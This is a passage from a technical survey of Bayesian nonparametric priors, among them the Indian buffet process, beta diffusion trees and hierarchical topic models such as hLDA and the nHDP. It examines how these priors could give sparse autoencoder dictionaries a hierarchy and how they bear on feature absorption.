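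A finite version of the IBP, with $K$ latents, is closer to an SAE. It draws a frequency $\pi_k$ for each latent from a Beta$(\alpha/K, 1)$ distribution, then switches latent $k$ on for each token with probability $\pi_k$. As $K$ grows, this model approaches the IBP. The average number of active latents per token is $\alpha/(1+\alpha/K)$, which is 39.98 for $\alpha = 40$ and $K = 65{,}536$.

### The frequencies behind the switches

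*Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process* (Thibaux and Jordan, 2007) showed that the beta process underlies the IBP, just as the Dirichlet process underlies the Chinese restaurant process. A draw from the beta process is an infinite list of features, each with its own frequency between 0 and 1. Once the list is fixed, tokens are independent. Unlike the weights of a Dirichlet process, the frequencies don't have to sum to one.

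After $n$ tokens, the posterior is another beta process, and the next token has existing feature $k$ with probability $m_k/(c+n)$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier tokens with that feature and $c$ is a concentration parameter (Princeton University lecture notes, 2007). With $c = 1$, this is the Indian buffet process rule.

The frequencies also have a stick-breaking form, which Teh, Görür and Ghahramani (2007) derived in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*. Start with a stick of length one, keep a random fraction of it, and record the length that remains as the frequency of the most common feature. Then shorten the stick again for the next feature:

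$$\pi_{(k)} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \nu_j, \qquad \nu_j \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, 1)$$

In the IBP with $\alpha = 40$, the most common feature has an average frequency of 0.98, the 28th about 0.5 and the 93rd about 0.1. Apart from a shift of one place, these match the survival probabilities that a stick-breaking prior gives to the latents of an ordered dictionary. But the IBP samples separately whether each latent is active, instead of drawing a single cutoff for all of them.

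### A Bayesian dictionary learner

The IBP says which features are on. To model activations, it needs dictionary vectors and strengths as well. Beta process factor analysis adds both, and Pasparakis, Kougioumtzoglou and Shields (2025) write the model out in *Joint space-time wind field data extrapolation and uncertainty quantification*. In SAE notation,

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ik}\, s_{ik}\, \mathbf{d}_k + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i,$$

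where $z_{ik}$ is the switch, $s_{ik}$ the strength and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ the noise. The strengths, the noise and the entries of the dictionary vectors all have Gaussian priors. The variance of a dictionary entry is one over the dimension, so the squared length of each vector averages one. The switches have beta-distributed frequencies.

The product $z_{ik}s_{ik}$ has the spike-and-slab prior that suits sparse codes better than the L1 penalty does. It can be negative, unlike a latent that has passed through a ReLU. The model also infers the amount of noise, so the designer doesn't have to set it. The prior's penalty for using a latent depends on how rare the latent is, whereas the L1 penalty depends only on how strongly the latent is active. Switching on latent $k$ lowers the log prior by $\log\big((1-\pi_k)/\pi_k\big)$, which is 3.2 bits for a latent with a frequency of 10% and 7.6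 bits for one with a frequency of 0.5%.

Pasparakis and colleagues used the model to fill in missing wind measurements. They simulated wind at 100 points, removed the records of 60, and fitted a dictionary of 512 vectors to blocks of the rest. The reconstructions had lower errors than those of a standard matrix-completion method. The model's uncertainty was also larger where its errors were larger, which is a useful property that an SAE doesn't have. However, the dictionary was far smaller than an SAE's, and the baseline wasn't another dictionary learner.

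### Does the prior expect enough features?

The number of new dishes falls as $\alpha/i$, so the expected total after $N$ customers is

$$\alpha\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1N\Big) = \alpha H_N.$$

With 40 features active per token and 500 million tokens, $H_N$ is about 20.6, so the expected total number of features under the one-parameter IBP is about 824. The total has a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is only 29. Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, also trained on 500 million tokens, has 65,536 latents. The expected total would reach that size only with about 3,180 active features per token.

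One parameter can't separately control the total number of features and the number per data point, so Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich added a second, $\beta$, to adjust the total. The $i$th customer now takes an old dish with probability $m_k/(i+\beta-1)$ and tries $\alpha\beta/(i+\beta-1)$ new ones on average. With $\alpha = 40$, setting $\beta \approx 107$ gives 65,536 expected features. The total still grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

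Teh and Görür (2009), in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, added a third parameter. Battiston and Luo (2025), in *An Infinite BART Model*, state this version in full and use it to decide which decision trees apply to each data point in a regression. Write $\delta$ for the concentration and $\eta$ for the new exponent. Customer $i+1$ takes an old dish with probability $(m_k - \eta)/(i+\delta)$, and the average number of new dishes is

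$$\alpha \prod_{j=1}^{i} \frac{j-1+\delta+\eta}{j+\delta}.$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$ gives back the original buffet. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the number of new dishes falls more slowly, like $i^{\eta-1}$, so the total grows like $N^\eta$. With $\delta = 1$, adding up the new dishes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{features}] \approx \frac{\alpha}{\eta}\left(\frac{N^\eta}{\Gamma(1+\eta)} - 1\right),$$

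where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For $\alpha = 40$ and 500 million tokens, this reaches 65,536 at $\eta \approx 0.305$. The three versions imply very different dictionaries:

| Version, with 40 active features per token | Expected features | Features on more than 10% of tokens | Extra features if the data double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 824 | 92 | 28 |
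| Two parameters, $\beta = 107$ | 65,536 | 0.005 | about 3,000 |
| Three parameters, $\eta = 0.305$ | 65,536 | 98 | about 15,500 |

The two-parameter version reaches the right size by making every feature rare, so it assigns almost no prior probability to a feature as common as "punctuation mark". The power-law version allows for about a hundred very common features and a long tail of rare ones, so it best suits a dictionary that should hold both general and specific features, out of the three.

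With 500 million tokens, the data would probably override the prior on how often a common feature occurs. The prior matters more for features that occur on only a few tokens, and those features make up most of the tail. Bussmann and colleagues chose the dictionary size of 65,536 rather than measuring how many features the language model has, so an exponent of 0.305 shows only that the prior can accommodate a dictionary of the usual size. Battiston and Luo put a prior on each of the three parameters and infer them.

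### Hierarchies of groups and of data points

The phrase "hierarchical Indian buffet process" usually refers to a model for grouped data. Thibaux and Jordan defined hierarchies of beta processes, in which a shared list of features has different frequencies in different groups. In the notation of the Princeton notes,

$$B \sim \mathrm{BP}(c_0, B_0), \qquad A_j \sim \mathrm{BP}(c_j, B), \qquad X_{ij} \sim \mathrm{BeP}(A_j).$$

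Here $B$ is the shared list, $A_j$ is group $j$'s version of it, and $X_{ij}$ is the set of features for data point $i$ in that group. BP stands for the beta process and BeP for the Bernoulli process, which independently turns each feature on or off.

Suppose the groups are novels, legal texts and computer code, and commas make up 4% of tokens overall. The frequency in each group then has a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/(c_j+1)}$, which is about 2 percentage points for $c_j = 100$ and 6 for $c_j = 10$. All the groups use the same comma feature, so the model doesn't have to learn it separately for each one. *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Hierarchical Indian Buffet Processes* (James, Lee and Pandey, 2023) extends this kind of sharing to features that aren't just on or off, including spike-and-slab versions.

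This hierarchy would help with activations from several kinds of text, but it doesn't link "comma" to "punctuation mark". Within a group, the two features still turn on independently of each other.

The tree in the phylogenetic IBP relates data points, not features. Heaukulani, Knowles and Ghahramani (2014) explain in *Beta diffusion trees and hierarchical feature allocations* that this prior arranges the rows of the binary matrix in a tree, so that nearby data points tend to share features. The features remain independent under the prior. For activations, such a tree could represent the similarity between tokens from the same passage, which the ordinary IBP does not model.

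### A tree over dictionary vectors

*The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009) builds a tree over features, called factors in the paper. Its goal was to infer biological pathways from gene-expression data, where each sample is a vector with one entry per gene. An IBP determines which genes each pathway affects, and a second prior, Kingman's coalescent, relates the strengths of those effects across pathways.

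The coalescent comes from population genetics, where it traces a set of individuals back to a common ancestor. Here, each pathway starts as a separate line. Going back in time, every pair of lines merges at the same rate until one is left, which produces a binary tree. The model then starts at the root and adds Gaussian noise along each branch in proportion to its length, so pathways that separated recently have similar strengths.

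Rai and Daumé's model has the wrong kind of sparsity and the wrong kind of tree for SAEs. Its dictionary vectors are sparse, but every factor is active in every sample. The tree makes some of these vectors similar, but its inner nodes add nothing to the reconstruction. An inner node above "comma" and "full stop" would be an average ancestor of their vectors, not a punctuation latent that fires on both.

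The model recovered structure well on a small problem. On synthetic data with 100 samples of 50 genes, built from a known *E. coli* network, it found the correct number of factors (eight) and almost exactly the right connections. On real breast-cancer data with 226 genes, Rai and Daumé trained on 151 samples and predicted clinical labels for another 100:

| Model | Classification error | Error on held-out expression values |
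|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17.5% | not applicable |
| Earlier Bayesian factor regression | 19.8% | 0.48 |
| IBP without the tree | 15.8% | 0.45 |
| IBP with the tree | 14.6% | 0.43 |

The tree lowered the classification error by 1.2 percentage points, or about one sample in a test set of 100. The reported spread covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same data, so the gain could easily be specific to those samples. Rai and Daumé left open whether the IBP itself could be made hierarchical.

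### Switching features on through categories

Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2012), in *Correlated Non-Parametric Latent Feature Models*, put structure on the switches. A data point first receives one or more categories, and each category is linked to a set of features. A feature can be on only if at least one of the data point's categories is linked to it. They compare three versions:

- In the DP-IBP, a Dirichlet process assigns each data point to one category, and an IBP links categories to features.
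- In the IBP-IBP, a data point can have several categories, and a feature is on if any of them is linked to it.
- In the noisy-or version, a linked category switches the feature on only with some probability, which rises with the number of linked categories. If one category works 90% of the time, two work 99% of the time.

A "comma" category could be linked to both the punctuation feature and the comma feature, and a "full stop" category to the punctuation feature and a feature of its own. The two categories would then share the punctuation vector, which would stay active for commas. But the "comma" category has no dictionary vector, and the model doesn't require "punctuation mark" to be active whenever "comma" is. A category linked to a single merged feature would be equally valid.

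Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani discuss the alternative of merging features that always occur together into one, which avoids modelling their correlation. They object that this makes inference less robust if one of the features is sometimes missing, as when a desk has no pen on it. The objection doesn't apply to "comma", because every comma has the punctuation feature.

Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani tested the models on 155 countries, 500 people's ratings of jokes, 251 gene-expression samples, 750 images from a robot and 398 Indian households. The DP-IBP predicted held-out values better than the plain IBP on every data set except the countries. However, an ordinary Dirichlet process mixture, which has no features, matched or beat the DP-IBP on four of the five. They attribute this largely to inference being much easier for plain clusters. They also write that clustering did better than any feature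 model on the country data, but the plain IBP comes first in their table of likelihoods.

Inference was harder in the more flexible versions. On synthetic images made from four blocks in nine combinations, the DP-IBP recovered both. On harder images where combinations could overlap, the noisy-or version often learned duplicate features, and removing them can take time exponential in the size of the data set.

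The size problem is also worse, because features are now drawn for each category rather than each token, and the number of categories grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, $N$. The expected number of features therefore grows like $\log \log N$. If a DP-IBP has 40 features per category and a concentration of 1, then 500 million tokens give about 21 categories and at most about 145 features. Raising the concentration to 1,000 gives only about 400 features. A power-law process at both levels might fix this, since the framework allows other processes in place of these two.

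### Buffets that feed other buffets

The cascading IBP extends this idea to any number of layers. Adams, Wallach and Ghahramani (2010) use it to infer the connections in a neural network in *Learning the Structure of Deep Sparse Graphical Models*. The first customers are the observed variables, such as pixels, and the dishes they choose are hidden units in the layer above. Those hidden units become the customers at a second buffet, whose dishes are the units of the next layer, and so on.

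The network stops growing when a layer has no units above it. This happens with probability one because a wide layer tends to produce a narrower one. In the one-parameter case, the expected number of units above a layer of width $K$ is $\alpha H_K$. With $\alpha = 3$, a layer of nine units has about 8.5 above it on average, and a layer of 100 has about 16.

Each unit has $\alpha$ parents on average, so the result is a layered network rather than a tree. A parent adds to a weighted sum that passes, with noise, through a smooth function, so a child can be strongly active when a parent isn't. The buffet process determines which units are connected, but not which are active for a given image.

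Adams and colleagues fitted the model to three sets of images and asked it to fill in the missing bottom half of test images:

| Images | Typical widths of the three hidden layers |
|---|---|
| 400 photographs of 40 faces | 70, 70, 70 |
| Handwritten digits, 50 training examples of each | 120, 100, 70 |
| 1,965 video frames of one face | 260, 120, 35 |

The lowest layer learned recognisable parts of faces, such as mouths and glasses, from the photographs, and small strokes from the digits. The model learned its depth and layer widths, but the evaluation was mostly visual and did not compare it with other methods. The evaluation also did not test whether the higher units are more general in the sense that matters here.

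### Beta diffusion trees

Heaukulani and colleagues' beta diffusion tree is the closest of these priors to a tree of SAE latents. It treats each data point as a particle that moves through a branching structure from time 0 to time 1. With tokens as the data points, it works as follows:

1. The first token starts as one particle at the root. At random times the particle may stop, or it may replicate. If it replicates, one copy continues along the original path and the other starts a new branch.
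2. Each later token also starts as one particle and follows the existing paths. At a branch point that $m$ earlier particles reached, and where $n_r$ of them replicated, it replicates with probability $n_r/(\theta_r + m)$.
3. At an existing stop point it stops with probability $n_s/(\theta_s + m)$, where $n_s$ of the $m$ earlier particles stopped.
4. It can also create new branch points and stop points, but less often on paths that many particles have already followed.
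5. The paths that reach time 1 are the features. A token has every feature whose path one of its copies follows to the end.

Suppose ten tokens have reached a branch point, four of them have replicated there, and $\theta_r = 1$. The next token replicates with probability 4/11. If it does, it can have both the feature at the end of the original path and the feature at the end of the branch. In the nested Chinese restaurant process, the token would follow only one path, so it could have only one of these features.

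The standard version still permits absorption. A copy of a token could take the comma branch and the original could then stop on the punctuation path, leaving the comma feature on and the punctuation feature off. Heaukulani and colleagues point out that setting the stop rate to zero prevents this. Every particle that enters a path then reaches its end, so the tokens on a branch are always a subset of those on the path it left. In their example, every shopping basket with the feature "toiletries" also has "household goods". The first path contains every token, so its feature would act as a constant offset in a model of activations.

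This gives the nesting that interpretability researchers want, but Heaukulani and colleagues left it for future work and allowed stopping in their experiments. They compared the beta diffusion tree with the plain IBP, the DP-IBP and the IBP-IBP on three data sets: 100 *E. coli* genes measured at 24 times, 161 countries with 15 development statistics, and 400 Indian households with 15 socioeconomic measurements. For each data set, they hid a tenth of the values in ten different ways. On all three, the tree had the highest median likelihood on the hidden values, and its advantage over the second-best model, the IBP-IBP, was statistically significant.

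In the country data, one feature covered many highly developed countries, and two others covered successively narrower groups of them. The nesting was looser among less developed countries, where many with the narrower feature lacked the broader one. In the Indian household data, the model found only two features in every run, which leaves very little hierarchy to test. The tree also relates the dictionary vectors as well as the switches, while all three baselines treat the vectors as independent, so the better predictions may not come from the nested switches.

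The part of the prior that relates the vectors favours absorption. Each particle path drifts through space at random, and its final position is the feature's dictionary vector. Two features that share a path until time $t$ have vectors with an expected correlation of $t$. If the comma branch leaves the punctuation path at time 0.7, the prior favours a comma vector with a correlation of about 0.7 to $\mathbf{g}$. This is close to the absorbing vector $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with $\mathbf{g}$, and far from the faithful vector $\mathbf{s}$, which has a cosine of zero. The distribution of the tree doesn't depend on how the particles drift, so a version for activations could keep the branching rule and draw the dictionary vectors independently.

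### What a parent gate does to the cost of absorption

In a parent-gated prior, each switch depends on the switch above it:

$$P(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_k P(z_k \mid z_{\text{parent}(k)}), \qquad P(z_k = 1 \mid z_{\text{parent}(k)} = 0) = 0$$

To see the effect on absorption, suppose 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 5% of those are semicolons, so 0.5% of all tokens are semicolons. The ideal code for an event of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long. The dictionary can represent a semicolon with two latents, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, or with one merged latent, $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$.

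With independent switches, the punctuation latent costs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits and the semicolon latent $\log_2 200 \approx 7.64$. Together they cost $\log_2 2{,}000 \approx 10.97$ bits, and the merged latent costs only 7.64. With a gate, the semicolon latent has a probability of 1/20 once punctuation is on, so it costs $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits:

| Prior on the switches | Separate latents | One merged latent |
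|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.97 bits | 7.64 bits |
| Gated by the parent | 7.64 bits | 7.64 bits |

The independent prior counts the probability of punctuation twice for each semicolon, because the probability of a semicolon already includes the probability of a punctuation mark. Merging the latents saves the 3.32 bits that this adds to each semicolon. The gate removes the double counting and therefore the incentive to absorb. This holds for any frequencies, since the parent's probability times the child's probability given the parent equals the child's probability.

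The merged latent in the second row can't be a child of "punctuation mark", because it fires while the punctuation latent is off. It has to sit at the top level of the tree, and the prior doesn't penalize it more for being there. So the gate makes the faithful solution only as good as the merged one.

The calculation also leaves out the latents that are off. When these are counted, the gated pair takes 0.4976 bits per token on average, against 0.4984 for two independent top-level latents, one for semicolons and one for all other punctuation. The independent pair takes more bits because it assigns some probability to tokens that are both, which cannot occur. This gives the faithful solution an advantage of only 0.14 bits per semicolon, and a prior that made the two top-level latents mutually exclusive would remove that advantage.

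The strengths matter more, because two active latents need two strengths and a merged latent needs only one. Suppose the dictionary vectors have length one, the strengths have a standard Gaussian prior, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. When we average over the possible strengths, the extra one takes about $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$ bits per semicolon, far more than the 0.14 bits gained. If the strengths of $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ always rise and fall together, the merged latent again takes fewer bits.

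If the two strengths vary independently, the merged latent can't fit both. If each strength has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the merged latent leaves an average squared error of $\tau^2$, which adds a penalty of $\tau^2/(2 \times 0.1^2)$ in natural-log units. This exceeds the penalty for a second strength once $\tau$ is above about 0.21, or a fifth of the average strength. Real variation in strength could therefore break the tie in favour of separate latents, but the amount of variation depends on the language model, not on the prior.

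Otherwise the designer has to break the tie. A penalty on the size or shape of the tree is unlikely to be enough, because the prior applies it once per latent, while each of the 2.5 million semicolons in 500 million tokens has its own switches and strengths. One option is to let a child share its parent's strength, so that the second latent needs no strength of its own. Another is a hard limit on the number of top-level latents. Ten merged punctuation latents would use ten of those places, while a faithful tree would use one. However, someone would have to choose the limit, as they now choose the length of the first Matryoshka prefix.

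## How good are the topic hierarchies that these priors learn from text?

Researchers have tried tree-structured priors on text more than on any other kind of data. The learned trees usually look sensible, and several of them predict unseen words better than flat topic models do. There is less evidence that the parent topics are general versions of their children, partly because the standard measures are based on different definitions of a good parent.

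### Recovering a known tree

Blei and colleagues first tested hierarchical LDA (hLDA), their topic model based on the nested Chinese restaurant process, on ten document collections generated from the model, so the true topic trees were known. Each collection had 100 documents of 250 words and a three-level tree. They then searched for the most probable tree for each collection. The search recovered the exact true tree for eight of the ten collections. One of the two failures had a single wrong path. In the other, the wrong tree had a higher posterior probability than the true one, so a better search wouldn't have helped.

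This was an easy test. With a vocabulary of 100 words and a topic parameter $\eta$ of 0.005, two words drawn from the same topic match 67% of the time on average, so a typical topic consists mostly of one or two words and hardly overlaps with the others. Each simulated document also followed a single path, as the model assumes, whereas real documents often mix subjects. Blei and colleagues warn that trees are harder to recover when topics are similar or words have several meanings.

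### Trees from scientific abstracts

They then fitted three-level trees to abstracts from three journals:

| Journal | Abstracts | Words | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | 68,000 | 25 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | 136,000 | 52 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 12,913 | 2.3 million | 56 |

The branches of the trees correspond to recognisable fields. For the computer science journal, the second level separates databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third level divides networking into verification and queuing. The third collection has 34 times as many words as the first but only about twice as many topics, partly because Blei and colleagues chose a lower $\gamma$ for it.

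Nobody scored these trees, so their quality can only be judged by inspection. The numerical test measured prediction. On the computer science abstracts, hLDA with unlimited depth gave held-out abstracts a higher probability than ordinary LDA did with any number of topics in a range around hLDA's 140. This is a good result for the tree, since LDA doesn't restrict which topics a document can mix. But Blei and colleagues chose the range to suit hLDA, and they expected LDA with more topics to predict better than hLDA on large collections.

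### More paths per document

The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) does not restrict each document to one path. Paisley and colleagues compared it with hLDA on the same three journals, using 5,000 abstracts from the largest. The table gives the average log probability of a held-out word, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Journal | nHDP | hLDA, variational inference | hLDA, sampling |
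|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | −5.405 | −5.433 | −5.392 |
| *Psychological Review* | −5.674 | −5.843 | −5.783 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | −6.304 | −6.574 | −6.496 |

On the largest collection, held-out words were about 21% more probable under the nHDP than under the better version of hLDA, but on the smallest the nHDP was slightly worse. The larger collections also have longer abstracts, so either collection size or abstract length could explain the trend. The nHDP also predicted held-out words better than LDA and a flat hierarchical Dirichlet process on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages. In the newspaper tree, the sports topic branched into individual sports, which seemed to branch into teams.

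Some of that structure, though it is unknown how much, came from the clustering used to initialize the model. Before fitting it, Paisley and colleagues grouped about 10,000 documents by their word frequencies, subtracted each group's average from its members, set negative values to zero, and grouped the remainders. They repeated this for each level and used the averages as initial topics. hLDA also depends on its starting point. Blei and colleagues note that users of such samplers usually restart them a few times and keep the most probable result, since different runs can settle on different trees.

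The nHDP was less sensitive to its settings. On Wikipedia, the global concentration parameter and the prior on topics made little difference because the data outweighed both. The per-document settings changed the shape of the tree somewhat but had little effect on prediction.

Tree-structured stick-breaking has also served as the prior in a topic model of 1,740 machine learning papers. The best version of this model predicted held-out papers better than the best version of LDA in all ten random splits of the papers. However, the tree organised the papers, not the topics. Each node had its own mixture of topics from a flat list, so the result doesn't show that the prior can learn general and specific topics.

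### Prediction and coherence can disagree

Good prediction doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the topics. The usual automatic check is coherence, which measures whether a topic's most probable words tend to occur together. It averages the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) over pairs of those words:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

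NPMI is 1 if two words always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never meet.

In *Tree-Structured Neural Topic Model*, Isonuma, Mori and colleagues (2020) compared a new model, the TSNTM, with hLDA and a flat neural topic model on newsgroup posts and Amazon reviews of laptop bags. They measured topic coherence and prediction, using perplexity for the latter. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per word, so lower is better.

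| Model | Coherence, newsgroups | Perplexity, newsgroups | Coherence, reviews | Perplexity, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat neural model | 0.201 | 931 | 0.102 | 472 |
| hLDA | 0.198 | 681 | 0.112 | 303 |
| TSNTM | 0.220 | 886 | 0.121 | 460 |

On the newsgroups, hLDA has the best perplexity but the least coherent topics. The perplexities aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for the neural models are upper bounds and those for hLDA are sampling estimates. But Isonuma and colleagues cite earlier studies that found perplexity to be a poor guide to interpretability, and one that found a trade-off between perplexity and coherence.

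### Neural models with and without the prior

The TSNTM keeps the stick-breaking formula but drops the nonparametric prior. A neural network computes each fraction from a Gaussian vector, so the fractions no longer have beta distributions. Hand-written rules set the size of the tree. A topic gets a new child if it covers more than 5% of the words, and the program deletes a branch that covers less than 5%.

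Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) restore the prior in *Tree-Structured Topic Modeling with Nonparametric Neural Variational Inference*. Their model, the nTSNTM, draws the weights of the most specific topics by stick-breaking, using a distribution that closely approximates the beta distribution but is easier to train. A learned matrix then assigns each topic to a parent. The prior therefore controls how many specific topics the model uses, and ordinary gradient training determines how they join into a tree.

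They also introduced two measures of a tree. Cross-level NPMI takes the top words of a parent and a child, leaves out any they share, and averages NPMI between the remaining words. Overlap is the fraction of top words that parent and child share. The results on the newsgroups, including the recursive Chinese restaurant process, an earlier model that lets a document use the whole tree, were:

| Model | Nonparametric prior | Coherence | Cross-level NPMI | Overlap |
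|---|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA | yes | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Recursive Chinese restaurant process | yes | 0.186 | 0.098 | 0.404 |
| TSNTM | no | 0.212 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| nTSNTM | on the specific topics | 0.237 | 0.122 | 0.053 |

The nTSNTM did best on all three measures, although the best flat model was about as coherent, at 0.240. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the two neural models also build their trees in opposite directions and link topics differently. Small gaps in coherence are also weak evidence, since Isonuma and colleagues found the TSNTM more coherent than hLDA on the newsgroups, while Chen and colleagues found the reverse on the same collection.

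Topics in a sensible tree should also get more specific with depth. Topic specialisation measures how far a topic's word distribution is from the whole collection's. Chen and colleagues found that specialisation rose steadily with depth in the nTSNTM, jumped between the second and third levels in hLDA, and was higher at the second level than at the third in the TSNTM. However, a meaningless topic made of rare words also scores high on this measure.

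### When parents resemble their children

Hierarchical affinity uses cosine similarity to compare a parent topic's word distribution with those of its own children and those of other parents' children. In each cell below, the first number is the similarity to the parent's own children and the second is the similarity to other parents' children.

| Model | Newsgroups | Reuters news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
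| hLDA | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Recursive Chinese restaurant process | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.35 |
| TSNTM | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.27 / 0.19 |
| nTSNTM | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.05 |

On two of the three collections, hLDA's parent topics were slightly more similar to other parents' child topics than to their own. Chen and colleagues read hLDA's newsgroup topics and found the second-level ones too general to serve as the parent of a branch, and the links between levels unclear.

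However, low affinity isn't always a fault. hLDA is supposed to put shared words in the parent topic and leave them out of the child. If a sports topic contains "game" and "team" and its basketball child contains only "rebound" and "dunk", their similarity is zero even though the hierarchy is right. The same is true of dictionary vectors, where absorption raises affinity by increasing the cosine between the punctuation and comma vectors from 0 to 0.71. The recursive Chinese restaurant process has the highest affinity, and its parents and children share 40% of their top words.

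Cross-level NPMI avoids this problem by ignoring shared words. hLDA still scores lowest of the four models on the newsgroups, so the affinity measure alone doesn't explain its weak parent topics.

Researchers don't agree on how much overlap is right. Eshima and Mochihashi (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, argue that parent and child topics need some words in common to be related, so the lowest overlap isn't necessarily the best. One of the measures in *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) is a compromise that gives a higher score when parents and children have words with similar meanings and a lower score when they repeat the same words. Another uses documents with known category labels and checks whether the specific topics keep documents from the same broad category together. This is a stronger test, but it needs a hierarchy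 that people have already labelled.

### Fragmented trees and human judgement

Eshima and Mochihashi found that hLDA's prior produced far too many topics. It created 517 topics on 2,225 BBC news articles from five subject areas, and 2,108 on 18,828 newsgroup posts. They trace this to stick-breaking, in which a topic's expected share of the words shrinks by a constant factor at each level, so deep topics end up tiny and similar. Neural models that use stick-breaking produced fewer topics, but these were not always distinct. In the TSNTM's tree for the BBC articles, three sibling topics had the same top five words in the same order ("said", "would", "tax", "government" and "election").

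Eshima and Mochihashi's own model, ihLDA, uses a nonparametric prior that extends tree-structured stick-breaking by taking larger fractions from sticks that are already short. By their approximation, the expected share of a break then falls roughly in proportion to one over the level, instead of exponentially. On the BBC articles, ihLDA found 38 topics when limited to three levels and 85 when allowed to go deeper, reaching a depth of six.

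They also ran one of the few human evaluations of topic trees, with crowdworkers and the BBC topics. The workers did three tasks:

1. They picked the odd one out of four sets of words, three of which came from the same topic.
2. They sorted four child topics under two parents.
3. They grouped sets of words from sibling topics by the topic they came from.

On every task, ihLDA did better than the worst existing model and either matched the best statistically or did better than it. hLDA was also competitive with the neural models, and Eshima and Mochihashi attribute this to its many narrow topics. The human tests therefore don't show that removing the nonparametric prior makes trees easier to understand, nor do they suggest that the prior alone makes them better. Eshima and Mochihashi add that a learned tree may not match the hierarchy a reader expects, because training includes no information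 about that hierarchy.

### Trees built with language models

Many recent methods convert documents to vectors with a pretrained language model and cluster the vectors, instead of using a nonparametric prior. *A Categorical Description of Hierarchical Topic Modelling* (2026) describes this approach. In *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora*, Haschka and Bakarji (2025) build the topic tree from regions where the vectors are dense.

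Singaravadivelan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *CobwebTM*, fit a tree of Gaussians to document vectors with 1,024 entries. Each document enters at the root and moves down. At each node, the algorithm can add it to the best child, give it a new child, merge the two best children, or split the best child into its own children. It chooses the option with the highest category utility,

$$\text{CU}(p) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid p)\,\big[U(p) - U(c)\big],$$

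where $U$ is the entropy of a node's Gaussian and $c$ runs over the children of node $p$. This score is the average reduction in uncertainty from learning which child a document belongs to. It allows the tree to grow with the data without any Bayesian prior.

On the newsgroups, CobwebTM scored 0.206 for coherence and 0.141 for cross-level NPMI, ahead of two recent neural models, TraCo and BoxTM, and of BERTopic, a popular clustering method. TraCo had negative cross-level NPMI on all three collections, so words from its parent and child topics tended to occur together less often than chance. BoxTM repeated almost no words between sibling topics, but its topics were barely coherent. On a collection of short news items, one version of BERTopic had slightly better cross-level NPMI than CobwebTM, 0.031 against 0.027. CobwebTM's tree also depends on the order in which documents arrive.

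Singaravadivelan and colleagues didn't compare CobwebTM with hLDA or the nHDP. Their results show that good document vectors and a simple clustering rule can produce a coherent tree, but not whether a nonparametric prior on the same vectors would do better. CobwebTM would make a poor dictionary for activations, because a comma node's mean would include the punctuation direction, as in tree-structured stick-breaking.

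*TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) compares hLDA with newer methods. Its system uses language models to extract short statements from customer feedback, merge duplicates, and group the results into a tree. On product reviews, its most specific topics covered 78% of the extracted statements, against 38% for hLDA and 45% for BERTopic. But TaxCE's first stage extracted those statements, and its last stage revises the tree to improve the same scores. The scores also cover only the most specific topics, not their parent topics. Three people who rated the trees preferred TaxCE's, but they didn't rate hLDA's.

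### Which findings apply to activations

Fragmentation probably carries over to activations, because it comes from the prior, not the data. A stick-breaking tree of features would give deep features very low prior probability, however common they are in the language model. The advantage of multiple paths should carry over too, and may be larger for tokens than for abstracts.

The function words at hLDA's root depend more on word counts, because a few words such as "the" and "of" make up a large share of any English text. In activations, the closest equivalent is the average activation, which an SAE already stores in its offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. But removing the most common component may just let the next most common one take its place. The root of Eshima and Mochihashi's BBC tree had no "the" or "of" among its top words, but it had "said", "year", "would", "also" and "people", which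 give little information about any article.

The starting procedure that Paisley and colleagues used would introduce feature hedging into the parent vector, and training would have to remove it. In the earlier punctuation example, 40% of punctuation marks are commas, so the average of the punctuation cluster, which is the initial parent vector, is $\mathbf{g}+0.4\mathbf{s}$, ignoring other features. Subtracting it leaves $0.6\mathbf{s}$ on commas and $-0.4\mathbf{s}$ on other marks.

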